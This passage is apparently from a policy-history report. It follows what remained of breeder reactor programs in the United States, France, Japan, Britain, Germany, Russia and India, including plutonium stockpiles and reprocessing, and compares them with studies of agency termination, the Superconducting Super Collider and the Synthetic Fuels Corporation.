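The result is impressive, but the tests covered only the loss of pumps and the loss of cooling. They did not cover a blocked coolant channel, which melted fuel in Fermi 1, or a fault that pulls the control rods out. EBR-II was also small, and neutrons escape more easily from a small core than from a large one, so designers of bigger reactors have to show by calculation that theirs would respond the same way. The 1986 data are valuable partly as a check on those calculations, much as the Loss-of-Fluid Test was for water-cooled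 reactors.

### Natrium

General Electric used the idea in PRISM, a modular sodium-cooled reactor design it worked on from the 1980s, and the Versatile Test Reactor was based on PRISM. The main descendant now under construction is Natrium, which TerraPower, a company founded by Bill Gates, is developing with General Electric's nuclear business. Like EBR-II, Natrium has metal fuel in a pool of sodium, but it is about thirteen times as powerful and will not breed fuel. It will produce 345 megawatts of electricity, nearly the same as Clinch River, and store heat in tanks of molten salt so that it can deliver up to 500 megawatts for a few hours.

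TerraPower started building the non-nuclear parts of its Natrium plant near Kemmerer, Wyoming, in June 2024. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued a construction permit for the reactor in March 2026. The company hopes to finish around 2030 and still needs an operating license. The government is paying up to $2 billion, half the expected cost. If Natrium counts as a successor to the breeder program, the share of peak budget retained rises to perhaps 15 percent during construction.

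The old program supplies much of the evidence behind the Natrium design. Its engineers rely on fuel irradiated decades ago in EBR-II and the Fast Flux Test Facility, and on the principle demonstrated in the 1986 tests. TerraPower also uses that principle to justify leaving out the heavy containment building that surrounds water-cooled reactors. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, has objected to removing a barrier on the basis of calculations. As with the Loss-of-Fluid Test, good safety research has ended up supporting a lighter requirement. Natrium's first fuel also contains a sodium bond, so after use it may need the same kind of treatment that Idaho is still giving EBR-II's fuel.

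### What is left of the 1977 decision

Carter's deferral of commercial reprocessing was a policy, not a law, and it applied to American companies for four years, until Reagan lifted it in October 1981. Nobody offered to finish the half-built reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, because by then fresh uranium was cheaper than recycled plutonium and there was no breeder industry to buy the product. England reports that industry experts put the cost of storing plutonium at $1 to $3 per gram per year. The only plant that ever reprocessed commercial fuel in the United States, at West Valley, New York, had closed in 1972, before Ford or Carter took a position on reprocessing. The United States has therefore continued to forgo reprocessing mainly because doing so saves money.

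Later presidents changed the policy several times. Clinton said in 1993 that the United States would not encourage the civilian use of plutonium, Bush tried to revive reprocessing, and Obama limited the work to research again. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the government to support recycling of used fuel and to offer surplus weapons plutonium to companies as reactor fuel. Oklo has announced a $1.7 billion recycling plant in Tennessee, with production planned for the early 2030s. No commercial plant is running yet, but the 1977 policy no longer prevents one.

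The part of Carter's policy that has lasted is in export law. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which he signed in March 1978, requires new nuclear trade agreements to give the United States a say over whether a partner may reprocess US-supplied fuel. Washington has used this right unevenly. It gave Japan advance permission in 1988, withheld it from South Korea for decades, and in 2009 obtained a promise from the United Arab Emirates not to reprocess at all. France, Britain and Japan continued their own breeder programs despite Carter's example, which had less effect than the export law.

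## Breeder reactors in France, Japan, Britain, Germany, Russia and India

In February 2010 the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of arms-control experts from seventeen countries, announced that the world had spent more than $50 billion on breeder reactors without getting one that could compete with an ordinary reactor. The announcement, *History and status of fast breeder reactor programs worldwide*, was the press release for the volume by Cochran and colleagues.

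The number is a rough estimate based on a database in which eight industrial countries reported their research spending from 1974 to 2007. In 2007 dollars, the United States reported $15 billion, Japan $12 billion, Britain $8 billion, Germany $6 billion and Italy $5 billion. These figures cover "fission and breeder" research, so some of the money may have gone to ordinary reactors. They leave out Russia and India, although the press release lists both among the spenders. France reported only $1 billion, which can't be right, because one French breeder cost about $14 billion.

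The French state spent about $17 billion on breeders between 1960 and 1986, and the Soviet Union and Russia spent about $12 billion. Using these figures as a rough correction raises the total to about $78 billion. If half of what the United States, Britain, Germany and Italy reported went to ordinary reactors, the total falls to about $61 billion. Japan's figure probably needs no correction, since it budgeted ¥1,480 billion for breeder research up to 2007, or about $12.5 billion at that year's exchange rate. So "more than $50 billion" is probably true, though the database doesn't establish it.

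The panel's critics mostly dispute what the money bought. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the volume's chapter on Russia, was the one contributor who rejected its pessimism. The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, takes a similar view in *Fast Neutron Reactors*, which counts more than 400 reactor-years of operating experience and calls fast reactors "poised to become mainstream".

| Reactor | Electric power | Operation | Outcome |
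|---|---|---|---|
| Phénix, France | 250 MW | 1973 to 2009 | Ran well until the late 1980s, then mostly idle for years |
| Superphénix, France | 1,240 MW | 1985 to 1996 | Closed by the government |
| Monju, Japan | 280 MW | 1994 to 1995, and briefly in 2010 | Closed by the government in 2016 |
| Prototype Fast Reactor, Britain | 250 MW | 1974 to 1994 | Closed when its funding ended |
| SNR-300, Germany | about 300 MW | Never | Sold as an amusement park |
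| BN-600, Russia | 600 MW | Since 1980 | Still running |
| BN-800, Russia | 864 MW | Since 2014 | Still running |
| Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor, India | 500 MW | First chain reaction in 2026 | Still being commissioned |

### Superphénix

France's breeder program started well. By 1988 the Phénix reactor had produced about 60 percent of the electricity it could have made running continuously at full power. From 1978 the military also took very pure plutonium from its blanket for weapons. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had approved Superphénix, a reactor five times as large, in April 1976, long before Phénix had built up that record. Workers immediately began preparing the site at Creys-Malville, between Lyon and Geneva. In December 1976 André Giraud, head of the French Atomic Energy Commission, forecast 540 commercial breeders in the world by 2000 and 2,766 the size of Superphénix by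 2025. The government issued the decree authorizing the plant in May 1977.

About 50,000 opponents demonstrated near the site in July 1977, and police grenades killed a teacher, Vital Michalon. In January 1982 activists fired five rockets at the unfinished building, causing little damage.

France's Superphénix reactor started in September 1985, and its troubles began in the spring of 1987 with a sodium leak from the tank that held fuel on its way in and out of the core. The designers had chosen the wrong material, and nobody could repair the tank. Engineers took ten months to work out how to refuel without it, and approval took another thirteen. Novatome, the engineering company, had already laid off 430 of its 750 employees because it couldn't send a bill until the plant entered commercial operation. When the tank leaked, the plant's owners found that the specialist who ran its electronic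 database had left, and they needed some time to get into the database.

In July 1990 a faulty compressor let air into the sodium coolant of France's Superphénix reactor, and the sodium took eight months to clean. That December heavy snow brought down the roof of the turbine hall. France's highest administrative court then annulled the license to restart, and the government did not issue a new one until July 1994. A leak of argon gas stopped the reactor again within months. In eleven years it generated 8.2 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 7 percent of what it could have generated at full power. Almost half of that came in 1996, its last year of operation.

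The decision to close Superphénix looks political. In February 1997 the court annulled the reactor's second license too. In June the new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, told parliament that "Superphénix will be abandoned". He needed the Greens for his coalition, and closing the reactor had been the first point in their platform.

The plant's finances were so poor that it would probably have closed anyway, and politics determined only when. The national Court of Auditors put operating costs at 1.7 billion francs a year and valued the electricity at 0.25 francs per kilowatt-hour. To cover those costs, even with construction written off, the plant would have had to sell 6.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 65 percent of its capacity. In 1996, its best year, it reached roughly a third. The president of the owning company put the full cost, including dismantling, at 65 billion francs, or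 about 8 francs for every kilowatt-hour the plant generated.

Some of the owners apparently knew this. Mycle Schneider, a critic of the program who wrote the volume's French chapter, advised the environment minister from 1998. He reports that one of the top five directors of EDF, the state electricity company and majority owner, asked him to tell the minister that she had a lot of support inside the company. The owners were also already trying to give the reactor a new purpose. When it shut down at Christmas 1996, they were preparing to use it for research on destroying long-lived waste.

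France kept its reactor engineers, and in 2000 the main organizations agreed to preserve their knowledge of breeders. France has postponed a planned successor, ASTRID, until after 2050. In 2003 the auditors expected dismantling Superphénix and managing its waste to cost about €2.1 billion. The owners planned to finish by 2025, but the work has continued past that date.

### Monju

Japan's first nuclear plan, in 1956, forecast that breeders would be in commercial use in the 1970s. By the 2006 plan, the forecast had slipped to around 2050.

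Japan's prototype breeder, Monju, on the Sea of Japan coast, first ran in 1994. On 8 December 1995, flowing sodium shook a temperature probe in a pipe until it broke. Hundreds of kilograms of sodium spilled out and burned, melting steel structures in the room. Nobody was hurt, and the sodium was not radioactive because it came from the secondary loop, which never touches the core, so the program could have survived the accident.

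The cover-up did far more damage than the accident. The state operator, the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation, released an edited video and hid the worst footage. After this came out, an official investigating the deception killed himself. Residents near Monju had already sued to stop the plant. A court ruled for them in 2003, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 2005.

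Monju restarted in May 2010 after being shut down for more than fourteen years. In August a three-tonne fuel-handling machine fell into the reactor vessel. Engineers got it out the next year, but the reactor never ran again. Inspectors later found that the operator had skipped checks on roughly 10,000 components, and in 2013 the regulator barred it from preparing a restart. In 2015 the regulator told the government to find another operator, but no suitable one came forward. In December 2016 the government decided to close Monju. By then it had spent more than ¥1 trillion (about $9 billion) on a reactor that had operated for about 250 days. Dismantling should take until fiscal 2047 and cost at least ¥375 billion, more than half of it for upkeep during that time.

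Japan's Monju reactor barely worked, yet it lasted for 21 years after its accident. Tatsujiro Suzuki, who wrote the volume's chapter on Japan, blames the institutions around it. The operator had a legal duty to develop breeders, and each reorganization passed that duty on to a successor. The nearby towns were furious about the cover-up, but large yearly payments from the government gave them a reason to want the reactor restarted. The council responsible for weeding out weak research projects gave Monju its top grade.

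Japan's breeder spending peaked at ¥77 billion in 1989 and was still ¥44 billion in 2007. Japanese prices hardly changed in between, so the program kept about 57 percent of its peak budget in real terms, although its main reactor, Monju, was shut for most of that time. In 2014 the government gave Monju a new purpose, as a center for research on reducing nuclear waste. The smaller Joyo test reactor has outlasted Monju. It has been idle since 2007, and its operator hopes to restart it in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027.

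### Dounreay and Kalkar

Britain built its breeders at Dounreay, on the north coast of Scotland. The first ran from 1959 to 1977. Tests shortly before it closed suggested that a fast reactor with metal fuel could cope with a cooling failure, years before the better-known American tests of 1986. The second, the Prototype Fast Reactor, had leaking steam generators for much of its first decade. In 1988 Margaret Thatcher's government, though it favored nuclear power, decided to stop funding the reactor because commercial breeders looked decades away. It shut down in March 1994. The cleanup is by far the program's largest legacy. It involves fuel stuck in the first reactor, a radioactive waste shaft where an explosion occurred in 1977, and radioactive particles on the seabed and nearby beaches. The work will continue into the 2070s.

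Germany built a breeder reactor at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, but never operated it. Construction began in 1973 with Dutch and Belgian partners, and the plant was essentially complete by 1986 at a cost of about 7 billion marks. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia, which had turned against breeders, withheld the final license, and the federal government gave up in March 1991 after fighting the state for years. In 1995 a Dutch businessman, Hennie van der Most, bought the site for a tiny fraction of its cost and turned it into an amusement park, with a swing ride that rises out of the top of the cooling tower. The conversion was possible because the reactor had never contained fuel, so the buildings were not radioactive. Of the reactors in this section, Kalkar returned the least for the money spent on it, but it was also one of the cheapest to clean up.

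### Russia and India

Russia's program has been slow but has not failed. The BN-600, in the Urals, has run since 1980 at about three quarters of its capacity, which is good for any reactor and extraordinary for a breeder. It had 27 sodium leaks between 1980 and 1997, 14 of which caused fires. Its designers had expected leaks and fires, so they put each steam generator in its own bunker and added a spare, which let the operators repair one while the reactor kept running. Cochran and colleagues credit the reactor's good record to the operators' willingness to carry on despite the fires.

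The BN-600 also avoided the hardest part of the breeder idea by running on enriched uranium instead of recycled plutonium. Soviet engineers started the BN-800 next door in the 1980s, but work stopped for nearly two decades and the reactor first ran in 2014. In 2022 it began running on a full load of plutonium fuel. The next design, the 1,220-megawatt BN-1200, received a license in 2025, and construction should start around 2027, over forty years after the BN-600 first ran.

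India has a better reason than most countries to want breeders, because it has little uranium and a lot of thorium. Its plan, which dates from the 1950s, is to make plutonium in ordinary reactors, use breeders to multiply the plutonium and turn thorium into uranium-233, and then run a third kind of reactor on the uranium-233.

India's small test reactor, based on the French Rapsodie, started in 1985, nine years late, and was available only about 20 percent of the time in its first twenty years. An accident in September 2002 helps to explain the low availability. A faulty valve let 75 kilograms of radioactive sodium spill onto the floor of a sealed cabin, and workers had to wait ten days for the radiation to drop. The cabin was full of nitrogen to keep the sodium from burning. Managers let in air so the workers could breathe, and the sodium caught fire. The powder used to put out the fires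 filled the cabin with dust. Managers eventually restored the nitrogen and sent workers in with air hoses. The cleanup took about three months.

India's full-size breeder is the Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor at Kalpakkam, on the southeast coast. Construction began in 2004, and the reactor was due to start operating in 2010. It achieved its first chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *First criticality for Indian fast breeder reactor*. Nuclear News' *India's PFBR attains criticality at last* (2026) lists supply problems, regulation and a late fuel plant among the causes of delay. IPFM's *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) gives the cost as ₹8,181 crore, or roughly $900 million, more than twice the original estimate. This is still much less than Superphénix cost. The government had planned to have five more breeders running by 2020.

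A reactor's first chain reaction produces almost no power. In May 2026 the operator expected India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor (PFBR) to start sending electricity to the grid in stages from December, according to DT Next's *BHAVINI seeks transmission line operation before PFBR deadline*. Nobody will know for some years whether the reactor is reliable. It is also outside international inspection, and by one estimate its blanket could yield 90 to 140 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for 20 to 30 warheads.

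### Plutonium for reactors that never came

The most expensive thing these programs left behind may be the industry built to supply them with plutonium. A breeder makes its own fuel once it is running, but it needs a large first load. Superphénix's core contained almost 5.8 tonnes of plutonium. Used fuel from an ordinary reactor is only about 1 percent plutonium, so that load required roughly 580 tonnes of used fuel, about thirty years' worth from a one-gigawatt reactor. A country that expected to have dozens of breeders in the 1990s therefore had to build reprocessing plants in the 1970s and 1980s.

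The reprocessing plants kept running even though the expected breeders did not appear. In 1997, the year Jospin gave up Superphénix, the French plant at La Hague separated about 17 tonnes of plutonium, about as much as all the French breeders had ever used. Britain opened a large reprocessing plant, Thorp, at Sellafield in 1994, the year its last breeder closed. By 2010 the world had about 250 tonnes of separated plutonium usable in weapons, compared with about 6 kilograms in the bomb dropped on Nagasaki.

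Britain has the largest civilian plutonium stock, about 140 tonnes, of which roughly 24 tonnes belong to foreign customers. It tried turning the plutonium into fuel for ordinary reactors, but the plant it built for this never came close to its planned output and closed in 2011. It also considered buying General Electric's PRISM reactor to burn the stock. In January 2025 the government gave up on reuse and decided to immobilise the British-owned plutonium in a solid, stable form at Sellafield and eventually bury it. Choosing a method and building a plant will take many years, and the country doesn't yet have a burial site.

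Japan owned about 44 tonnes of plutonium at the end of 2024. Less than 9 tonnes were in Japan, about 22 were in Britain (and are included in the British total) and about 14 were in France. It had owned about 46 tonnes around 2009, so fifteen years of trying to use the plutonium had barely reduced the stock.

Japan is nevertheless about to start separating more plutonium, if it can finish its reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, in the far north of Honshu. Construction began in 1993 and was due to end in 1997. The operator has postponed completion 27 times, most recently to the end of March 2027. Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026) quotes the local governor as saying that it "will definitely be delayed" again, while the government insists that the date stands. IPFM's *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027* (2024) attributes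 the latest delay mainly to a review of how the ground under the plant would move in an earthquake. The regulator worried that the operator was letting the schedule dictate the work.

Under the company's plan, described in IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026), Rokkasho would separate 3.2 tonnes of plutonium in fiscal 2030, and the fuel factory beside it would use 2 tonnes. The remaining 1.2 tonnes would add to Japan's stockpile of separated plutonium. Official policy since 2018 has been to shrink that stockpile, as the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) restated in March, and the power companies must publish their plans for using the plutonium each year. Japan can follow both the plan and the policy only if its reactors burn plutonium considerably faster than they have so far.

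### Why reprocessing carries on

Fuel contracts kept the European reprocessing plants going. Foreign power companies, mainly Japanese and German, paid in advance for much of the construction of Thorp and the newest plant at La Hague. In the late 1990s about half of La Hague's work was for foreign customers. Cancelling the contracts would have meant returning money and, worse, used fuel that the customers had nowhere to put. Thorp closed in 2018 after completing its contracts. Germany withdrew from reprocessing by changing its law. From 1994 power companies could plan to bury used fuel without reprocessing it, and after 2005 they could no longer send it abroad to be reprocessed.

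Japan's most important agreement is a local one. In 1998 the company building the Rokkasho reprocessing plant promised the prefecture and the village that it would take the used fuel away if reprocessing became too difficult. The plant's pool now contains nearly 3,000 tonnes, and the power stations that sent the fuel are short of space. Yamaguchi (2026), in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*, reports that the pools at three of them will be full within five years. Cancelling Rokkasho could therefore force the government to shut down working reactors. In 2012 the government drew up a plan to abandon nuclear power by the 2030s. After the village's leaders threatened to send the fuel back, the government kept reprocessing in the plan, although it made very little sense for a country giving up reactors.

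Japan's law on deep burial covers the waste left after reprocessing but not used fuel itself, so burying used fuel directly would need new legislation. Another law makes the power companies pay into a reprocessing fund, and the Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2026) reviews the spending plan of the body that runs it. nuclear-news' *Japan aims to increase its reliance on nuclear power, but headwinds remain* (2026) noted in September that the government still had not chosen a disposal site for the reprocessing waste.

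None of these arrangements requires a working breeder, but officials still need the prospect of one to justify them. France turns its plutonium into fuel for ordinary reactors, which can efficiently reuse it only once. It then stores the used plutonium fuel in the hope that fast reactors will eventually consume it. If France and Japan announced that they no longer expected breeders to be built, they would have to classify much of their stored fuel as waste and find somewhere to bury it.

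### What happened to the safety rules

The sodium fires led to better engineering practice. Monju's engineers redesigned the temperature probes and arranged to drain a leaking pipe faster. In March 1994, French engineers were cleaning the last 100 kilograms of sodium out of a tank at the closed Rapsodie reactor. They added a heavy alcohol to react with it gently, but the mixture ran out of control and exploded, killing an experienced engineer. France has since banned heavy alcohols for this work. The ban mostly affects people who dismantle breeders, and that work will continue for decades.

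Monju also slowly affected how Japan supervised its nuclear industry. In 1995 the Science and Technology Agency both funded the reactor and oversaw its safety, much as the American Atomic Energy Commission had done until 1974. After the cover-up, the government set up a review committee that included a critic of nuclear power, and it demoted the breeder from the goal of Japanese policy to one option among several. The operator also filed a false report about a fire and explosion at another of its plants in 1997. The government replaced the operator with a new body in 1998 and abolished the Science and Technology Agency in 2001.

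Responsibility for nuclear safety then moved to an office inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so the conflict of interest remained. Japan created an independent regulator only in 2012, mainly because of the Fukushima disaster the year before. Within four years, the regulator's findings had led to the decision to close Monju. The rules that ended the program came more from Fukushima, which had a different kind of reactor, than from Monju's own accident.

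The plutonium stocks led nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China and Japan, to agree in 1997 on guidelines for managing civilian plutonium. Each promised to publish its holdings every year through the International Atomic Energy Agency. Much of what outsiders know about the British and Japanese stocks comes from these reports. The guidelines are voluntary and set no limit on how much plutonium a country may hold. China stopped publishing after its report for 2016, and India never joined.

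### Did politicians stop breeders too early?

Defenders of the breeder can reasonably argue that it was never fairly tested. Superphénix closed just after its best year, and Kalkar never ran because a state government refused to allow it. Phénix recycled some of its plutonium three times, which shows that the fuel cycle can work. Russia, the one country that kept going, has a reactor that has produced power reliably for over forty years. Ordinary reactors also had bad early years, and they improved because companies built hundreds of them.

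Kalkar is the strongest example of politics stopping a breeder, since nobody can say how it would have performed. The rest of the case for that explanation is weaker. Breeders were well funded in France, where the Atomic Energy Commission spent 50 percent more on breeder research between 1973 and 1996 than it did on ordinary reactors. The commission estimated in 1986 that Superphénix had cost 2.58 times as much per kilowatt as an ordinary plant. French governments of left and right supported nuclear power throughout those years, but none ordered a second Superphénix. Politicians also continued to support breeders despite poor results, most obviously Monju in Japan.

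The disagreement is over whether the extra cost of a breeder would have fallen enough as countries built more of them. Because uranium was cheap, that cost had to fall almost to zero, and no Western country was going to build dozens of expensive reactors to find out whether it would. Only Russia might still answer the question. If the BN-1200 can match the cost of Russia's ordinary reactors, the critics will have been wrong about the engineering. At the start of 2026, after more than four decades of steady government support for breeders, Russia had still not begun building the BN-1200.

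## What the cases have in common and where they differ

American missile defense is the only one of these programs known to have had a larger budget twenty years after its original peak than at that peak. Most of the others lost their budgets but kept some buildings and skilled people, and those that had run a reactor also had to pay for cleanup. The table compares the programs on six questions. The budget columns give the share of the peak budget that remained, adjusted for inflation, and the number of years since the peak.

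| Program | Budget after about 5 years | Budget after about 20 years | Organizations | Facilities | People and skills | Safety norms | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear aircraft | 13% (3 years) | No figure, probably near zero | None of its own | Idaho test buildings, in use for decades | About 100 people in Idaho moved to space reactors | None directly | Traces in Georgia, demolition in Idaho |
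| Molten-salt reactor | No figure | Zero, apart from cleanup | Oak Ridge, which had other work | The reactor building | Retired engineers, vital in 1994 | None | Fuel salt still in its tanks |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 62% (5 years) | 162% (17 years), 120% (23 years) | Missile Defense Agency | Test range and simulation center | Engineers and contractors | Exemptions from purchasing rules | Little of its own |
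| Strategic Computing | A little over 80% (3 to 7 years) | No figure | DARPA, which had other work | A chip-making service | Researchers and shared tests | None | None |
| American breeder | About 70% (7 years) | No figure; under 4% after 45 years | Argonne, which had other work | A reactor dome and a studied site | Fuel data and the 1986 tests | A say over reprocessing abroad | Sodium-bonded fuel, due for treatment by 2035 |
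| Japanese breeder | No figure | 57% (18 years) | The operator, under new names | An idle test reactor | Reactor engineers | Better probes and pipe drains | Monju until 2047, plus plutonium |
| French, British and German breeders | No figure | No figure | National atomic agencies | Reprocessing plants, an amusement park | French reactor engineers | A ban on one cleaning method | Dounreay into the 2070s, plus plutonium |

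The successors used to calculate these shares differ by case. For the aircraft, they are the two research lines in the 1962 budget; for missile defense, the same agency under its later names; for Strategic Computing, the program's own account; and for the United States and Japan, breeder work alone. A broader definition of successor would change some of the shares greatly.

Most of the American organizations in the table were older than their crash programs and had other work. Oak Ridge, Argonne and DARPA each lost a program and kept operating. Only the Missile Defense Agency exists because of its crash program.

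### Four explanations

One explanation is that programs survive when their organization can change its goal, though many attempts to do this failed. Missile defense fits the explanation best, and Oak Ridge did something similar when it turned an aircraft reactor into a design for a power station. But nobody found a funded mission for the Fast Flux Test Facility. Superphénix's owners were preparing to study nuclear waste when the government closed the reactor, and Monju got a waste mission two years before it closed. Oak Ridge outlived the molten-salt program because it had other work, so a flexible organization may survive even when its program does not.

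Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016), in *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, tested the idea on 142 independent federal agencies between 1933 and 2011, 74 of which had ended by 2011. They read each agency's statement of purpose in the annual *United States Government Manual* and counted every purpose added or dropped as a change of mission. Then they estimated how these changes affected the hazard rate, the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then.

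Overall, changing the mission made no measurable difference to an agency's hazard, but the timing did. Agencies that changed their mission the year before Congress passed a law about them had about seven times the usual hazard, while those that changed it two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual hazard. Boin and colleagues conclude that an agency does best to wait for orders before changing its mission.

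The sevenfold figure needs some caution because the study's averages and correlations imply that only about five of the terminations can have involved an early change of that kind. An agency may also rewrite its mission because it sees trouble coming in Congress. Still, the pattern fits most of the cases. President Bush and Les Aspin set missile defense's new goals and the organization followed, whereas Superphénix's owners looked for a new purpose themselves. Monju doesn't fit, since the government chose its waste mission.

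Regional and contractor interests are the explanation that economists have studied most. *The Technology Pork Barrel* (Cohen and Noll, 1991) presents case histories of six federal attempts to develop technology: the supersonic airliner, communications satellites, the space shuttle, the breeder reactor, solar cells and synthetic fuels. It compares each program's costs with its benefits and traces the decisions to continue, redirect or end it. Only the satellites proved worthwhile, as Cohen confirmed in an interview (Michaud, *Linda R. Cohen, Associate professor of economics, UC Irvine*, 1991).

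One explanation for why failing projects keep their funding is that research produces results slowly and politicians need results before the next election, so they start building before the research is finished. Construction spreads contracts over many districts. The workers who would lose their jobs if the project were cancelled know who they are, while each taxpayer would save a few dollars and hardly notice. On this account, a project can run for years after it stops making economic sense.

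Local interests seem to delay the end of a program more often than they prevent it. They protected Clinch River until October 1983, when Congress ended it. They did less for the nuclear aircraft, which had over 7,000 contractor employees and a worried governor but was ended by a single presidential message. MacPherson complained that only Oak Ridge cared about molten salt while the sodium breeder had contracts everywhere, yet the breeder outlasted molten salt by only seven years. Japan is the exception, because towns near the plants received yearly payments and could threaten to send used fuel back.

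The simplest explanation is that useful buildings were reused, and it accounts for most of the facilities column. The Idaho workshops had neighbors who wanted them and the Georgia laboratory had none, while Kwajalein was a good target site for test missiles under any program. But no building saved its program's budget. The Fast Flux Test Facility is the clearest counterexample to this explanation, because it was a better machine than most of the reused ones and the government still closed it permanently.

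Legal duties explain the cleanup work and much of the reprocessing. The Energy Department still looks after the molten salt because it can't be left unattended. Foreign contracts kept the British and French plutonium plants running after the breeders had closed. In 1978, the law that authorized Clinch River kept the president from closing it. But a legislature or president can also remove a duty. Germany changed its law on reprocessing, and the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty six months after giving notice.

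Each explanation covers different columns of the table. Missile defense is hard to learn from because it had all four factors: an organization that could change its goal, contractors and host towns, a useful test range and, from 1999, a law that made national missile defense official policy.

### How often agencies die

The belief that government programs never end draws heavily on the work of the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), he listed the organizations inside the executive departments in 1923 and checked which still existed in 1973. Only 27, about 15 percent, had disappeared.

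Kaufman admitted that this sample favored survivors. It left out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, as well as independent agencies, which may be easier to close. Many of the 1923 agencies also performed basic functions of the state.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) fixed the first problem by following agencies from their creation. Lewis used the *United States Government Manual* to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that 251 had ended by 1997. The paper gives this share as 62 percent, but the correct figure is 59 percent, as in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The agencies existed for a total of about 6,550 agency-years, so a little under 4 percent ended each year. At a constant rate, half of all new agencies would end within about eighteen years.

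Lewis used a statistical model to find out what raised the rate at which agencies ended. The rate was about two-thirds higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president under whom the agency began, about twice as high when one party held both the White House and the House of Representatives, and more than twice as high in wartime. Agencies that Congress had created by law ended about half as often as those the executive branch had set up alone.

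By that measure, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization was in serious danger in 1993, because a Republican defense secretary had created it by order and Democrats now held the presidency and both houses of Congress. Aspin renamed it and gave it a smaller goal. Lewis does not count a name change as an ending, so such an agency would count as surviving in his data.

Lewis's definitions would count the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress abolished in 1974, as dead, although its laboratories and contractors went on working for the agencies that replaced it. Lewis notes that another agency usually takes over a dead agency's functions. He also left out research institutions, citing the Jet Propulsion Laboratory as an example. Crash programs leave behind this kind of organization, so his death rate may be too high for the laboratories in these cases.

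Later work complicates the role of party politics. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) followed 63 organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term. Only 16 still existed in 2007, and over half had lasted twelve years or less. Of those that ended, 83 percent did so while the Democrats, who had created them, held the presidency and Congress. Many had dealt with the Depression, which had since ended.

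Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that an agency's risk of being ended peaks about five years after it begins. They argue that politicians watch how an agency performs before ending it because the decision is hard to undo. If crash programs behave like ordinary agencies, one that survives ten years has passed its period of highest risk.

### The Super Collider and the Synthetic Fuels Corporation

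Two other programs make a useful check, because they were large and expensive and left very little.

The Superconducting Super Collider was meant to be the world's most powerful particle accelerator, with a 54-mile underground ring south of Dallas. It had no military urgency, so it is not quite a crash program, but the Reagan administration promoted it as a way to restore American leadership in physics. The Energy Department told Congress in 1989 that it would cost $5.9 billion. By 1993 unofficial estimates ran from $11 billion to over $13 billion, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Summary Audit Report on Lessons Learned from the Superconducting Super Collider Project* (1996). The department had counted on other countries for a large share of the money, but none of the seven it approached gave any cash.

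GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (April 1992) told Congress that continued funding became more likely as the investment grew and construction advanced. That is a reasonable account of how such projects usually go, but Congress ended the collider eighteen months later.

By then the federal government had spent about $1.6 billion, and Texas had contributed $279 million plus land and services, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1994). After inflation, that is very roughly half of what the nuclear aircraft cost. In March 1994 the department estimated that closing the project would cost $568 million, including $173 million to settle subcontracts and $78 million in severance for 2,595 people. Officials cut the cost of restoring the site from $110 million to $25 million, partly by deciding to let the tunnel flood instead of filling it back in.

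The supercollider left about 15 miles of tunnel, a magnet laboratory, a refrigeration plant and some offices. A Texas panel considered about 60 ideas for reusing them and recommended a superconductivity center, a regional computing center, and a center for cancer treatment and isotope research. In 2013 a chemical manufacturer occupied the site, according to Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* (2013). About half the project's scientists left physics, and some went into finance.

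The collider counts against the regional explanation. Texas had put its own money in, and the state's enthusiasm for jobs helped opponents portray the project as pork. Under a 1990 agreement, the government had to repay Texas if it cancelled the project. That duty survived the cancellation, but it got in the way of reuse. In April 1994 the department accepted that the state had invested about $500 million, according to GAO's *Texas's Collider Claim* (1994). Until the two sides settled, nobody knew who owned the equipment. The state's attorney general had put a legal claim on virtually every magnet and computer, Physics Today (1994) reported. "Frankly, we're waiting on the lawyers," the department's chief scientist in Dallas told the Los Angeles Times (1994).

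The collider was also not built at an existing laboratory. *A bridge too far* (Riordan 2016), a historian's account, compares it with CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which builds each new machine as an extension of the last and reuses the parts. If the collider had gone to Fermilab, the existing accelerator laboratory near Chicago, the staff could have worked on other things when Congress cut the budget. Riordan admits that politics made this nearly impossible, because a project that large had to be open to bids from every state. He and his co-authors estimate that starting from scratch in Texas added about $2 billion to the cost.

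The Synthetic Fuels Corporation had even less to leave. Congress created it in 1980, for a limited period, to help companies make substitutes for oil and natural gas out of coal and shale. It offered loans and guarantees but built nothing itself, so it had no laboratories and only a small office staff. By early 1984 it had made a final commitment to just one project. It closed in 1986 after six years, close to the age when Carpenter and Lewis find the risk of closure highest.

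An article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that generally opposes such spending, put the federal loss on synthetic fuels at $3 billion and quoted Cohen and Noll's judgment that the program "had a quality of madness to it". Half of that loss could come from one plant, the Great Plains project in North Dakota, which turned coal into gas. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation offered it up to $720 million in price guarantees, but the Energy Department rejected the terms on 30 July 1985. Two days later the owners defaulted on a $1.54 billion federally guaranteed loan, according to GAO. An electric cooperative later bought the plant, the main physical survivor of the synthetic fuels effort, and kept it running for decades.

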